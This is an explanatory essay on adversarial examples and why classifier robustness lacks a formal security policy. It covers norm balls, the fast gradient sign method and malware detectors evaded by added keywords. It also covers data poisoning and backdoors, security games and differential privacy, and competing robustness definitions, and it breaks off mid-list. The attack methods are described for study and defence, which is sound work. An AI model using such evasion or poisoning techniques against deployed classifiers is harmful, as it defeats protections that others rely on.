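# Robustness to small perturbations in machine learning: why it lacks a clear security policy, and the arms race that follows

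## Classifiers, small perturbations and security policies

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into cats, dogs and aeroplanes. Classifiers built by machine learning match or beat people on many such tasks, but an attacker can often make one fail by changing an input so slightly that a person would notice no difference. Researchers call an input designed to make a model err an adversarial example, and they call a model robust to the extent that it still classifies such inputs correctly. They have worked on robustness for more than twenty years, and attackers still tend to win. Part of the reason may be the lack of a precise goal. Other branches of computer security usually start from a precise statement of what must never happen, but nobody has written one for classifiers.

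### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. An MNIST classifier assigns one of ten labels to every such list, including the vast majority that look like television static.

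With only two labels, most classifiers work by computing a score and checking its sign: below zero means legitimate, say, and zero or above means malicious. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, which here means the inputs whose score is exactly zero. (With more labels there is one score per label, and the boundary runs wherever the top two tie.)

To build the score function, developers choose a family of functions, such as neural networks of a certain size, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers inside, called weights, until the function makes few errors on a large set of labelled examples. The result is an approximation, which Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, draw as two curves. One is the task's true boundary, where one class turns into the other. The other is the model's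 boundary, which runs close to the first but does not match it everywhere. Inputs that fall between the two curves get the wrong label. Few natural inputs fall there, so the model can be very accurate on ordinary test data, but an attacker deliberately searches for such inputs.

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a way to measure it. A perturbation is a list of numbers added to the input, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The two most common norms in the literature are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Brightening all 784 pixels in an image of a digit by 0.01 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 but an ℓ2 size of 0.28, while turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under both norms.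 An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the brightening but forbids the single-pixel change, whereas an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows both.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within some distance ε of a given input. Much of the research is about whether an attacker can start from an input that the model gets right and find another input in the ball that the model gets wrong. Researchers use norm balls largely for a practical reason, which Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*: paying people to label every attack image would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead choose an ε for which they expect the true label to stay the same throughout the ball, and give every input in the ball the original input's label. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but does not model a real security problem.

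### How small changes add up

Take the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

Suppose a linear classifier has a thousand weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε to each input value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each one with a negative weight. Each of the thousand terms rises by 0.1ε, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100ε. With ε = 0.01, the score rises by 1. If the classification threshold is zero, an input that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4 and is classified differently, although none of its values changed by more than 0.01.

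Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because changes with randomly chosen signs mostly cancel. Testing this classifier with random noise would therefore not reveal the problem.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In general, if there are n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker can move the score by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is. With 100,000 inputs and the same weights as above, changing each input by 0.0001 would be enough. Goodfellow and his coauthors tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a change that is visible but leaves the digits easy for a person to read.

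Deep neural networks are not linear, but over a short distance one can treat them as if they were. The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, does exactly that. The attacker computes how the model's error would respond to a tiny increase in each input, then moves every input by ε in whichever direction makes the error grow:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the perturbation, J is the error measure used in training, and ∇ₓJ is the list of J's slopes with respect to the inputs. A step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google.

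Later measurements count against Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks fail because they are too linear. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so the explanation requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay in different regions, and that the network's response changed slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum over 1,000 inputs therefore fully explains the weakness of a linear classifier, but only part of a deep network's. It shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and leaves open why the deep network is so sensitive to them.

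### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were evading classifiers before researchers studied the problem. By the early 2000s they were getting past email filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and each time the filters caught up, the spammers changed tactics. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a formal game in *Adversarial Classification*. They worked out which changes would get a spam message past a naive Bayes filter with the least effort. Such a filter adds up the evidence from each word separately.

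Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by using gradient descent to lower the detector's score. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

Later the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same to deep networks for images. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried. On MNIST, the classifier was still right about half the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while designed changes roughly a sixteenth as large fooled it every time.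 Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

That paper introduced the name "adversarial examples", and many later authors date the field from it. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, object that this overlooks a decade of work on spam and malware. The meaning of the name has also changed. Goodfellow, who coined it, now prefers a definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, regardless of the size of the perturbation. Small perturbations are the special case researchers have studied most.

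### Policy, mechanism and assurance

Security engineers ask three separate questions about a system, and Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, sets them out in a short table. What is the system supposed to do? That is the policy. How does it do it? That is the mechanism. Does it really work? The evidence on that point is the assurance. (Elsewhere in computing, people call the same things specification, implementation and correctness.)

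One of Lampson's examples is an office network. The policy allows machines inside to reach the Web but no other internet service, and allows nobody outside to reach in. The mechanism is a firewall that passes outgoing web traffic and blocks everything else. For assurance, an engineer can read the firewall's rules and try to get a forbidden connection through. Because the policy is exact, everyone can agree on whether such an attempt succeeded.

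Policy and mechanism can fail independently. Airport screeners let the September 2001 hijackers carry short knives because the rules permitted them. The fault was in the policy, so better screeners would not have helped.

Lampson points out that a computer cannot enforce the policy "Only authorised employees may see confidential information" until someone has specified exactly which information is confidential and which employees are authorised. The policy also requires both that unauthorised people are kept out and that authorised employees can get access. A computer that is switched off meets the first requirement but not the second. Anderson, Stajano and Lee complain in *Security Policies* that organisations often use "security policy" to mean "a collection of platitudes". They reserve "security policy model" for a short statement, usually a page or less, of the protection properties that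 a system must have, which can serve as the basis for mathematical analysis.

Assurance is harder in security than in ordinary engineering. Lampson observes that a program can have many happy users and still contain thousands of bugs, because everyday use takes it through very few of its possible states. Attackers deliberately steer it into the others. Similarly, a classifier's high accuracy on ordinary test images does not show how it will perform on images chosen by an attacker.

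Engineers also need a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. Biggio and Roli divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In the PDF experiment, the attacker's goal was to have a malicious file labelled harmless. The attacker either knew the detector completely or could only train a rough copy of it on 100 files, and the attack worked nearly as well with the copy. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to the file, which was the limit on capability. A norm ball is also a limit on capability, since it restricts how far the attacker may move an input. The threat model describes the attackers a defender must consider, and the security policy states what must remain true whatever those attackers do.

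Much useful security falls short of this standard. House locks do not stop a determined burglar, and Lampson argues that real-world protection depends mostly on making break-ins harder and punishing burglars, because perfect defences are too expensive. A formal policy has the narrower value of giving designers a specific property to prove.

### Two policies that hold against unknown attacks

Cryptography is the standard example. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) attributes much of cryptography's progress to researchers formally defining the "security game", including the adversary's capabilities and goals. A common version of the game for encryption runs as follows.

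1. A referee generates a secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and hands both to the referee.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and returns the encrypted text.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Before guessing, the attacker may also ask the referee to encrypt any other messages, as well as either of the original two. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The encryption scheme satisfies the policy if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better:

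Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ + negligible

An attacker is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length. Its advantage is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. In plain words, nobody with realistic computing power can tell two encrypted messages apart.

This is stricter than it looks, because it rules out any scheme that always turns the same message into the same encrypted text. The attacker can ask for an encryption of the first message, compare it with the text from step 3, and win every round. Such a scheme fails even though nobody has recovered the key or read a message they did not already know. To pass, a scheme has to mix fresh randomness into every encryption. Cryptographers usually prove that a scheme passes by showing that any winning attacker would also yield a fast method for solving some mathematical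 problem that they believe to be hard, so the guarantee depends on that belief. The guarantee also covers only attacks that the game allows, which do not include stealing the key from a laptop.

Differential privacy is the second example, and it comes from a field much closer to machine learning. A hospital might train a model on patient records and want to release it without exposing anyone. The informal goal is that the release should reveal almost nothing about whether any particular patient was in the data. The formal version, as Papernot gives it, is an inequality:

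Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

M is the algorithm that processes the data, here the training procedure, and it must be randomized. The datasets d and d′ differ in exactly one person's record. S is any set of possible outputs, such as the models that would lead an insurer to raise a certain patient's premium. The left side is the probability that the output falls in S with one dataset, and the right side is the same probability with the other dataset, multiplied by e^ε. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions, and for every S. A smaller ε (unrelated to the radius of a norm ball) gives a stronger guarantee. If the premium would rise with probability 10% without the patient's record, then at ε = 0.1 it rises with probability at most about 11% with it. At ε = 1 the limit is about 27%. At ε = 5 the limit is so high that the guarantee is nearly worthless,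 so someone still has to choose a sensible ε.

One mechanism that satisfies the policy is a survey technique. A surveyor asks people an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A person therefore says yes with probability ¾ if that is their true answer and ¼ if it is not. The ratio between the probabilities of either reply is at most 3, so the inequality holds with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes, because the coins distort the total in a known way.

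The same separation of policy, mechanism and assurance works for machine learning. In PATE, a method that Papernot describes, engineers split the sensitive data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers by vote, so one person's record can affect at most one model's vote. An accounting procedure called the moments accountant then provides assurance by analysing the votes and estimating how much of the permitted ε has been used. This assurance is possible because the policy is exact.

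Neither policy refers to a specific attack technique. The encryption game covers every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented. Differential privacy goes further and, as Papernot notes, assumes nothing about the adversary, so the same inequality holds against future analysts with better methods and faster computers. Designers who meet either policy do not have to devise a new defense each time somebody invents an attack. According to Papernot, machine learning has no comparable policy for correct predictions.

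## Why the correct behaviour of a classifier has no formal statement

A policy for correct predictions would have to specify which inputs a classifier must handle and the right answer for each. Papernot argues that nobody knows how to write such a policy, and that the usual methods of computer security depend on having one.

### What the policy would have to define

Engineers can check a classifier at three stages. Before release, they can verify it by trying to prove that it meets its requirements. While it is in use, they can screen its answers by running it on each input in isolation and then deciding whether to release the result. Afterwards, they can audit it by searching its logs for violations. Each check compares what the classifier does with what it should do, so each needs a policy.

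Papernot's informal policy is that the classifier should make correct predictions on all valid inputs and do nothing else. The last clause rules out backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that some trigger in the input produces an answer of the attacker's choice. Most people would accept this policy as what they want, but proving that a classifier follows it requires exact definitions of "correct" and "valid".

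In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. A programmer might start with two legs, an upright posture and a face, but would then have to deal with wheelchairs, umbrellas and people seen from behind. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network. Developers use machine learning for such tasks because they have many examples of right answers but no rule that produces them, and without that rule they have no formal definition of correct behaviour.

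A "valid" input is no easier to define. The digits that could occur in practice are a tiny and poorly defined subset of the possible MNIST inputs, and Papernot points out that identifying this subset is part of what people want machine learning to do. Papernot gives the example of an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If someone submits the records of a patient whose only problem is nearsightedness, the model still has to pick one of these three categories, however well it has learned its training data. Neither the model nor the data determines whether the result is a wrong prediction or the input was invalid.

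Goodfellow and Papernot note in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that many compilers also have undefined behaviour for some inputs. But a programming language's definition can specify which programs it doesn't cover, and nobody has a comparable document for photographs.

This problem exists even though a trained network is a known function that a computer evaluates step by step. Some networks have complete specifications. For example, if a network's job is to sort a list, its output must contain the same items in the right order. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues expect traditional specifications to work for networks of that kind, but call a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, where the task mimics human perception. So Papernot's argument applies to tasks that people define by their own judgement,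 which are also the tasks where machine learning is most useful.

### Checking a classifier without a policy

Machine learning developers mostly rely on testing. Goodfellow and Papernot explain why this is too weak for security. Finding n inputs that make a system fail shows that at least n such inputs exist, but a security guarantee requires showing that at most n exist. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fail against a slower and more thorough attack. Statistical learning theory provides upper limits on error, but they are often too conservative for engineers to use. They also usually cover only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and an attacker has no reason to draw from that source.

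Verification could supply the missing upper limit. The tools that Goodfellow and Papernot describe prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. But nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs whose neighbourhoods matter. The neighbourhoods are also somewhat arbitrary, because the true region of unchanged meaning is presumably larger than a small norm ball and less regular in shape. Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that verification has to begin by defining the set of legal inputs, which brings back the original problem.

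Software testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. If a program treats negative numbers separately and no test used one, the coverage report will show lines that never ran. Coverage works badly for a neural network because any single input, such as one photograph of a cat, typically runs every line of code. Some researchers count activated neurons instead, but Papernot objects that a network's logic lies in complex arrangements of many neurons. In a network with only 100 neurons, one input that activated them all would give full coverage, although it would test only one of about 10³⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons.

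Screening out answers that the model gives with low confidence has a similar weakness. Classifiers usually compute confidence by raising e to the power of each label's score and dividing each result by the total. If two labels score 1 and 0, the confidence in the leading label is 73%, but if they score 5 and 0, it is 99.3%. An attacker who can alter the input can often enlarge the scores enough to pass a threshold of, say, 99%. Even without an attacker, high confidence means only that the model assigns low probability to every competing label based on its training data, whether or not those data are relevant. The model could therefore place the nearsighted patient in the diabetes group with 99% confidence.

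Papernot prefers Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new input and checks whether their labels agree. This gives a better estimate of uncertainty, but it measures how well the training data support a prediction, which is still a proxy for correctness.

Auditors face the same obstacle, because correct predictions have no counterpart to the privacy parameter ε that the moments accountant tracks. When a log shows that a model labelled an image "yield sign", someone has to look at the image to tell whether the result is acceptable or a violation.

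### The training data as the specification

In practice, a labelled dataset serves as the specification. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, each made of 3,072 numbers. At 256 levels per number, about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images are possible, and the training set labels 50,000 of them. A vast number of functions match all those labels but differ from each other on other images. Training produces one of these functions, and nothing in the usual procedure favours the rule a person would use.

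Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, investigated how different the model's rule can be. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f shifted so that its average is zero, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

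E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature such as furriness probably survives a tiny change to each pixel, but a faint pattern might not. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, because both kinds of feature reduce the error on the training set.

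To find out whether classifiers really use fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image they picked a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to another one.
3. They perturbed the image slightly, so that the classifier gave it the target label, and then stored it under that label. A person would see a normal photograph of a cat labelled "deer".
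4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

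Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule version is more striking because its visible content is misleading. If every training cat is labelled "deer", a model that learned from the visible cats should call the test cats deer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contained patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the class of ordinary photographs. If so, a classifier that relies on these patterns is doing what it was trained to do, and the mistake is to treat the training data as a full statement of what people wanted.

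### How well the result has held up

Some of the visible content may have leaked into the experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear model on only ten simple features that provably resist small perturbations. The model reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label images, so robust features explain a good part of that result. It reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule images, so leakage does not explain the fixed-rule result.

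The broader claim in the paper's title needed more correction. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fooled one network but left ten others unaffected. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, against 23.7% with the standard attack. These adversarial examples exploited quirks of one network and contained nothing useful for the new classifier to learn.

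Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing the bugs would not be enough. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations were not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images still scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, which the second partly copies. Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like copying occurs, but say that the second network learns useful features from the labels. A mediocre model might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green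 backgrounds with frogs, and that association helps it recognise real frogs. They also point to Nakkiran's images, whose labels matched a trained network's answers just as well but taught a new network almost nothing about the real classes. Useful features seem to me the better explanation of both results.

 

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that fragile, or non-robust, features are real features. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using four training methods, three of which learn without labels (for instance, by filling in hidden parts of a picture). They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features are thus useful mainly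 to a model that learns from labels, which fits the view that the labels are an incomplete specification.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) treats the two explanations as complementary. It reproduced the mislabelling result, then tested whether each attack on a network also shifted the outputs of four copies trained from different random starting points. It counted an attack as a bug if the copies' outputs did not shift. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the perturbations were very small, while larger perturbations mostly exploited features of the data.

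One of Nakkiran's examples suggests that a vague goal is not the only cause of poor robustness. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, which is easy to specify, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images, a tenth of them with wrong labels, until it fitted almost all of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust classifier. The network was vulnerable despite the clear goal because the training procedure used only the flawed labels, not the goal itself.

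### Papernot's questions for a security framework

Papernot asks whether a guarantee should concern the training algorithm, the data, or both. Differential privacy concerns only the algorithm and holds for any dataset. Robustness seems to depend on the data as well, though the evidence for this has weakened. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote a training set to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rewritten images still contained non-robust features.

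Nakkiran gives a reason for one framework to cover both attacks during training and attacks on the finished model, because the same perturbations work for both. Since the labels are symmetric, the fixed-rule experiment also works in reverse. An attacker who slightly perturbs every CIFAR-10 training image, leaving the labels correct, can make the resulting classifier give the wrong label the rule assigns 43.7% of the time.

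Papernot also wants definitions that work outside computer vision. Limits based on norms suit images, where every pixel can change a little, but make less sense for PDF files, because an attacker cannot add a fraction of a keyword.

### When a partial specification is useful

Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. Nobody has formally stated everything a web browser should do, yet engineers can prove useful properties of browser code. One is memory safety, which means a program never reads or writes outside the memory allotted to it. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of deadlock freedom, which means a program's parts never get stuck waiting for one another. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that completely specifying a deep learning model is infeasible and recommends working on partial specifications.

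A security rule can be useful even without a complete policy. Engineers can state memory safety without knowing what a program is for, and the same rule applies to a browser and a payroll system. But a classifier that labels a stop sign as a yield sign may break no such rule, because its code runs correctly and the only error is that the label doesn't match the sign.

One could instead define the right label as the one most people would choose. This resembles how many datasets get their labels, but a verification program cannot ask people about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network as the reference. For example, a driving network might be required to slow down whenever the reference network detects a stop sign. Regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*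 (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the reference network. Since adversarial examples often fool several networks at once, an altered sign might fool both, and the proof would still succeed.

A more promising approach is to look for properties that people can state exactly without defining the whole task. Seshia, Desai and colleagues catalogue many of them, but not all would make good security policies. Memory safety is useful for two reasons: no correct program has to violate it, and programs that satisfy it are free of a fault that attackers really exploit. The same test works for any proposed property P:

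- Every correct system satisfies P.
- Every system that satisfies P is free of some real harm.

Enforcing P would cause errors if a correct system could violate it, and proving P would be wasted effort if satisfying it prevented no harm. Applying the test requires agreement on one narrow consequence of correctness, not a full definition of it.

Under one rule from the catalogue, a bank that approves a loan applicant must also approve any applicant who differs only in having a higher income. People can agree on this rule without being able to define creditworthiness, and it prevents a recognisable injustice. A bank that refuses everybody also satisfies it, so it is only a partial specification. A similar rule could help the PDF detectors that attackers evaded by adding keywords. Adding harmless words to a malicious file does not make it harmless, so it should never change a correct detector's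 answer from "malicious" to "harmless". A detector that provably obeyed this rule would be immune to that attack.

Global robustness does not follow from correctness. It requires any two inputs closer than some distance β to receive the same label. Suppose someone gradually blends a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, in steps smaller than β. The label may not change at any step, so the cat and the dog must get the same label. If such a chain connects every pair of images, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can comply. An accurate classifier can also violate demographic parity, a fairness rule under which the chance of a given answer must not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. For example, an accurate test for a disease that is more common in women will give women positive results more often. People may still want parity for reasons other than correctness.

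Seshia, Desai and colleagues also suggest specifying the whole system instead of the classifier. An automatic braking system should satisfy

always (car moving ⇒ distance to nearest obstacle > Δ)

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. This plainly concerns a real harm and avoids having to define what a pedestrian looks like. (Engineers would need some assumptions about the surroundings, since even a perfect car cannot stop others from driving into it.) It does not say what the camera's classifier must do, however. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the classifier's inputs from the rule, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network. For a spam filter or a photo library there is no braking distance to fall back on.

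Most verification research has settled on local robustness, which requires a constant answer within a set distance of one given input. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of writing functional specifications for images and text, where local robustness is still well defined. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such requirements "properties" rather than "specifications", because the second word would imply that there is a sufficiently general language for writing them. Local robustness is exact enough for a computer to check, but it describes correct behaviour only if a correct classifier would never need to change its answer within the chosen distance.

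## What a robust decision boundary is, and whether an accurate classifier can have one

Researchers define robustness in several ways, which differ in how they treat inputs near the true boundary between two classes, where a small change to the input can change the correct answer. The definitions usually agree on inputs away from this boundary but can conflict on inputs close to it, and a perfect classifier fails to meet some of the definitions.

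### Three definitions

Let h(x) be the model's label for an input x, and c(x) the true label. An attacker replaces x with some x′ at most ε away. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what counts as success for the attacker:

| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
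| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Under the prediction-change definition, a robust model gives the same answer for every input in the ball, even if that answer is wrong. Under the corrupted-instance definition, that answer must also be the true label of the original input. Under the error-region definition, the model must classify every input in the ball correctly, including any whose true label differs from the original's. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". The risk under each definition is the probability that an attacker can succeed on a randomly drawn input.

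If the model classifies x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the true label is also constant throughout the ball, all three definitions coincide. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers from −1 to 1, all equally likely. The true label is "negative" below 0 and "positive" from 0 upwards, and ε is 0.2. One model classifies every input correctly. Another puts its boundary slightly too high, at 0.1.

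From −0.15, the attacker can reach any point between −0.35 and 0.05. The misplaced model predicts "negative" throughout that range, which is the true label of −0.15, so it is robust there under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the attacker can move to 0.03, where the true label is "positive" and the model still predicts "negative", so the attack succeeds under the error-region definition.

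From a starting point of 0.1, the attacker can reach anything between −0.1 and 0.3. The perfect model correctly switches at 0, so its prediction changes within the ball. At −0.05, its prediction differs from the true label of the starting point. The perfect model therefore fails the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions here, although it is never wrong, and passes only the error-region definition.

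(A model that switches at 0.3 separates the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Around 0.05 its answer is "negative" throughout the ball, so it never changes, but the true label of 0.05 is "positive".)

Over the whole line, the risks are as follows:

| | Perfect model | Model that switches at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0% | 5% |
| Prediction-change risk | 20% | 20% |
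| Corrupted-instance risk | 20% | 20% |
| Error-region risk | 0% | 25% |

Only the error-region definition gives the perfect model a better robustness score than the flawed one. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the task is to determine whether certain bits of a string contain an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those bits changes the right answer, so a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100%.

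Both groups prefer the error-region definition for this reason. However, checking it requires the true label of every x′, which for photographs would require a formal statement of correct behaviour that nobody can write. Most experiments use the corrupted-instance definition because checking it requires only the model and the dataset's label for x.

The missing labels also limit what a model can learn. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every natural input. The true rule might be "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and a learner can't tell which from any amount of natural data. Ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer, since both rules give the same answers on natural inputs. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues show that whatever the learner chooses, its error-region risk is at least one half under one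 of the two possible truths. They extend the argument to every non-trivial family of rules on strings of bits. If the inputs may come from any source, no learner for such a family can guarantee a low error-region risk from a reasonable number of random examples, even against an attacker who can change only one bit.

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) compare six measures of robustness, two of which allow a small share of wrong answers in the ball. They report that researchers have never agreed on which one truly represents robustness.

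### Why a constant answer cannot hold everywhere

The example of the cat blended into a dog showed that a model whose label stays constant around every input must give the same label to any two images connected by a chain of small steps. Such a chain connects every pair of images, because any brightness between two legal values is also legal, so every point on the straight line between two images is itself a possible image. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, ten steps are enough to connect any two MNIST images. A model that satisfies the prediction-change definition at every possible input therefore gives every input the same label.

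Letting the radius vary from input to input does not help, as long as it is never zero. Every input that the model labels "cat" has a ball around it containing only "cat" inputs, which makes the set of "cat" inputs open. The set of all other inputs is open for the same reason. By definition, a connected space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap, so one of the two sets must be empty.

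The corrupted-instance definition is stricter still. If it held everywhere, the model would be both constant and correct, so the truth would have to be constant too. A perfect model, however, satisfies the error-region definition everywhere. The 2023 thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes that when the ball covers the whole input space, the best possible model is a constant function under the corrupted-instance definition and the truth itself under the error-region definition.

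One repair is to require a constant answer only within ε of each naturally occurring input, so the model's answer can change somewhere in between. This works only if natural inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between two such inputs would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

The other repair is to let the model decline to answer. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an extra output, ⊥, for "no reliable answer". They call a model globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, both receive the same label or at least one receives ⊥. On the line, the perfect model would satisfy this by returning ⊥ for every input from −0.1 to 0.1, because any two inputs on opposite sides of that strip are more than 0.2 apart.

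Leino and colleagues determine when their network should abstain by computing a limit K on how fast each score can change, so that moving the input by a distance t changes the score by at most Kt. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 2, K is 1 for both, and the attacker can move the input by 1. At worst the leading score falls to 4 and the other rises to 3, so the answer cannot change. If the second score had been 3.5, it could have risen to 4.5, and the network would abstain. Their network gave a correct and provably stable answer on 63% of MNIST test digits when the attacker could move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.58. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that the same construction works for any classifier, by keeping its answer wherever someone can prove that the answer is stable and abstaining elsewhere.

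A model that always abstains is globally robust, just as Lampson's switched-off computer leaks no secrets, and so is a model that gives every input the same wrong label. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note that if a model has a "don't know" class, an attacker could still easily push images into it. That may be harmless in a photo library, but it could be serious in a car that has to decide whether to brake.

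### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Even near natural inputs, an accurate classifier with constant answers may not exist. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task that has none. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%.
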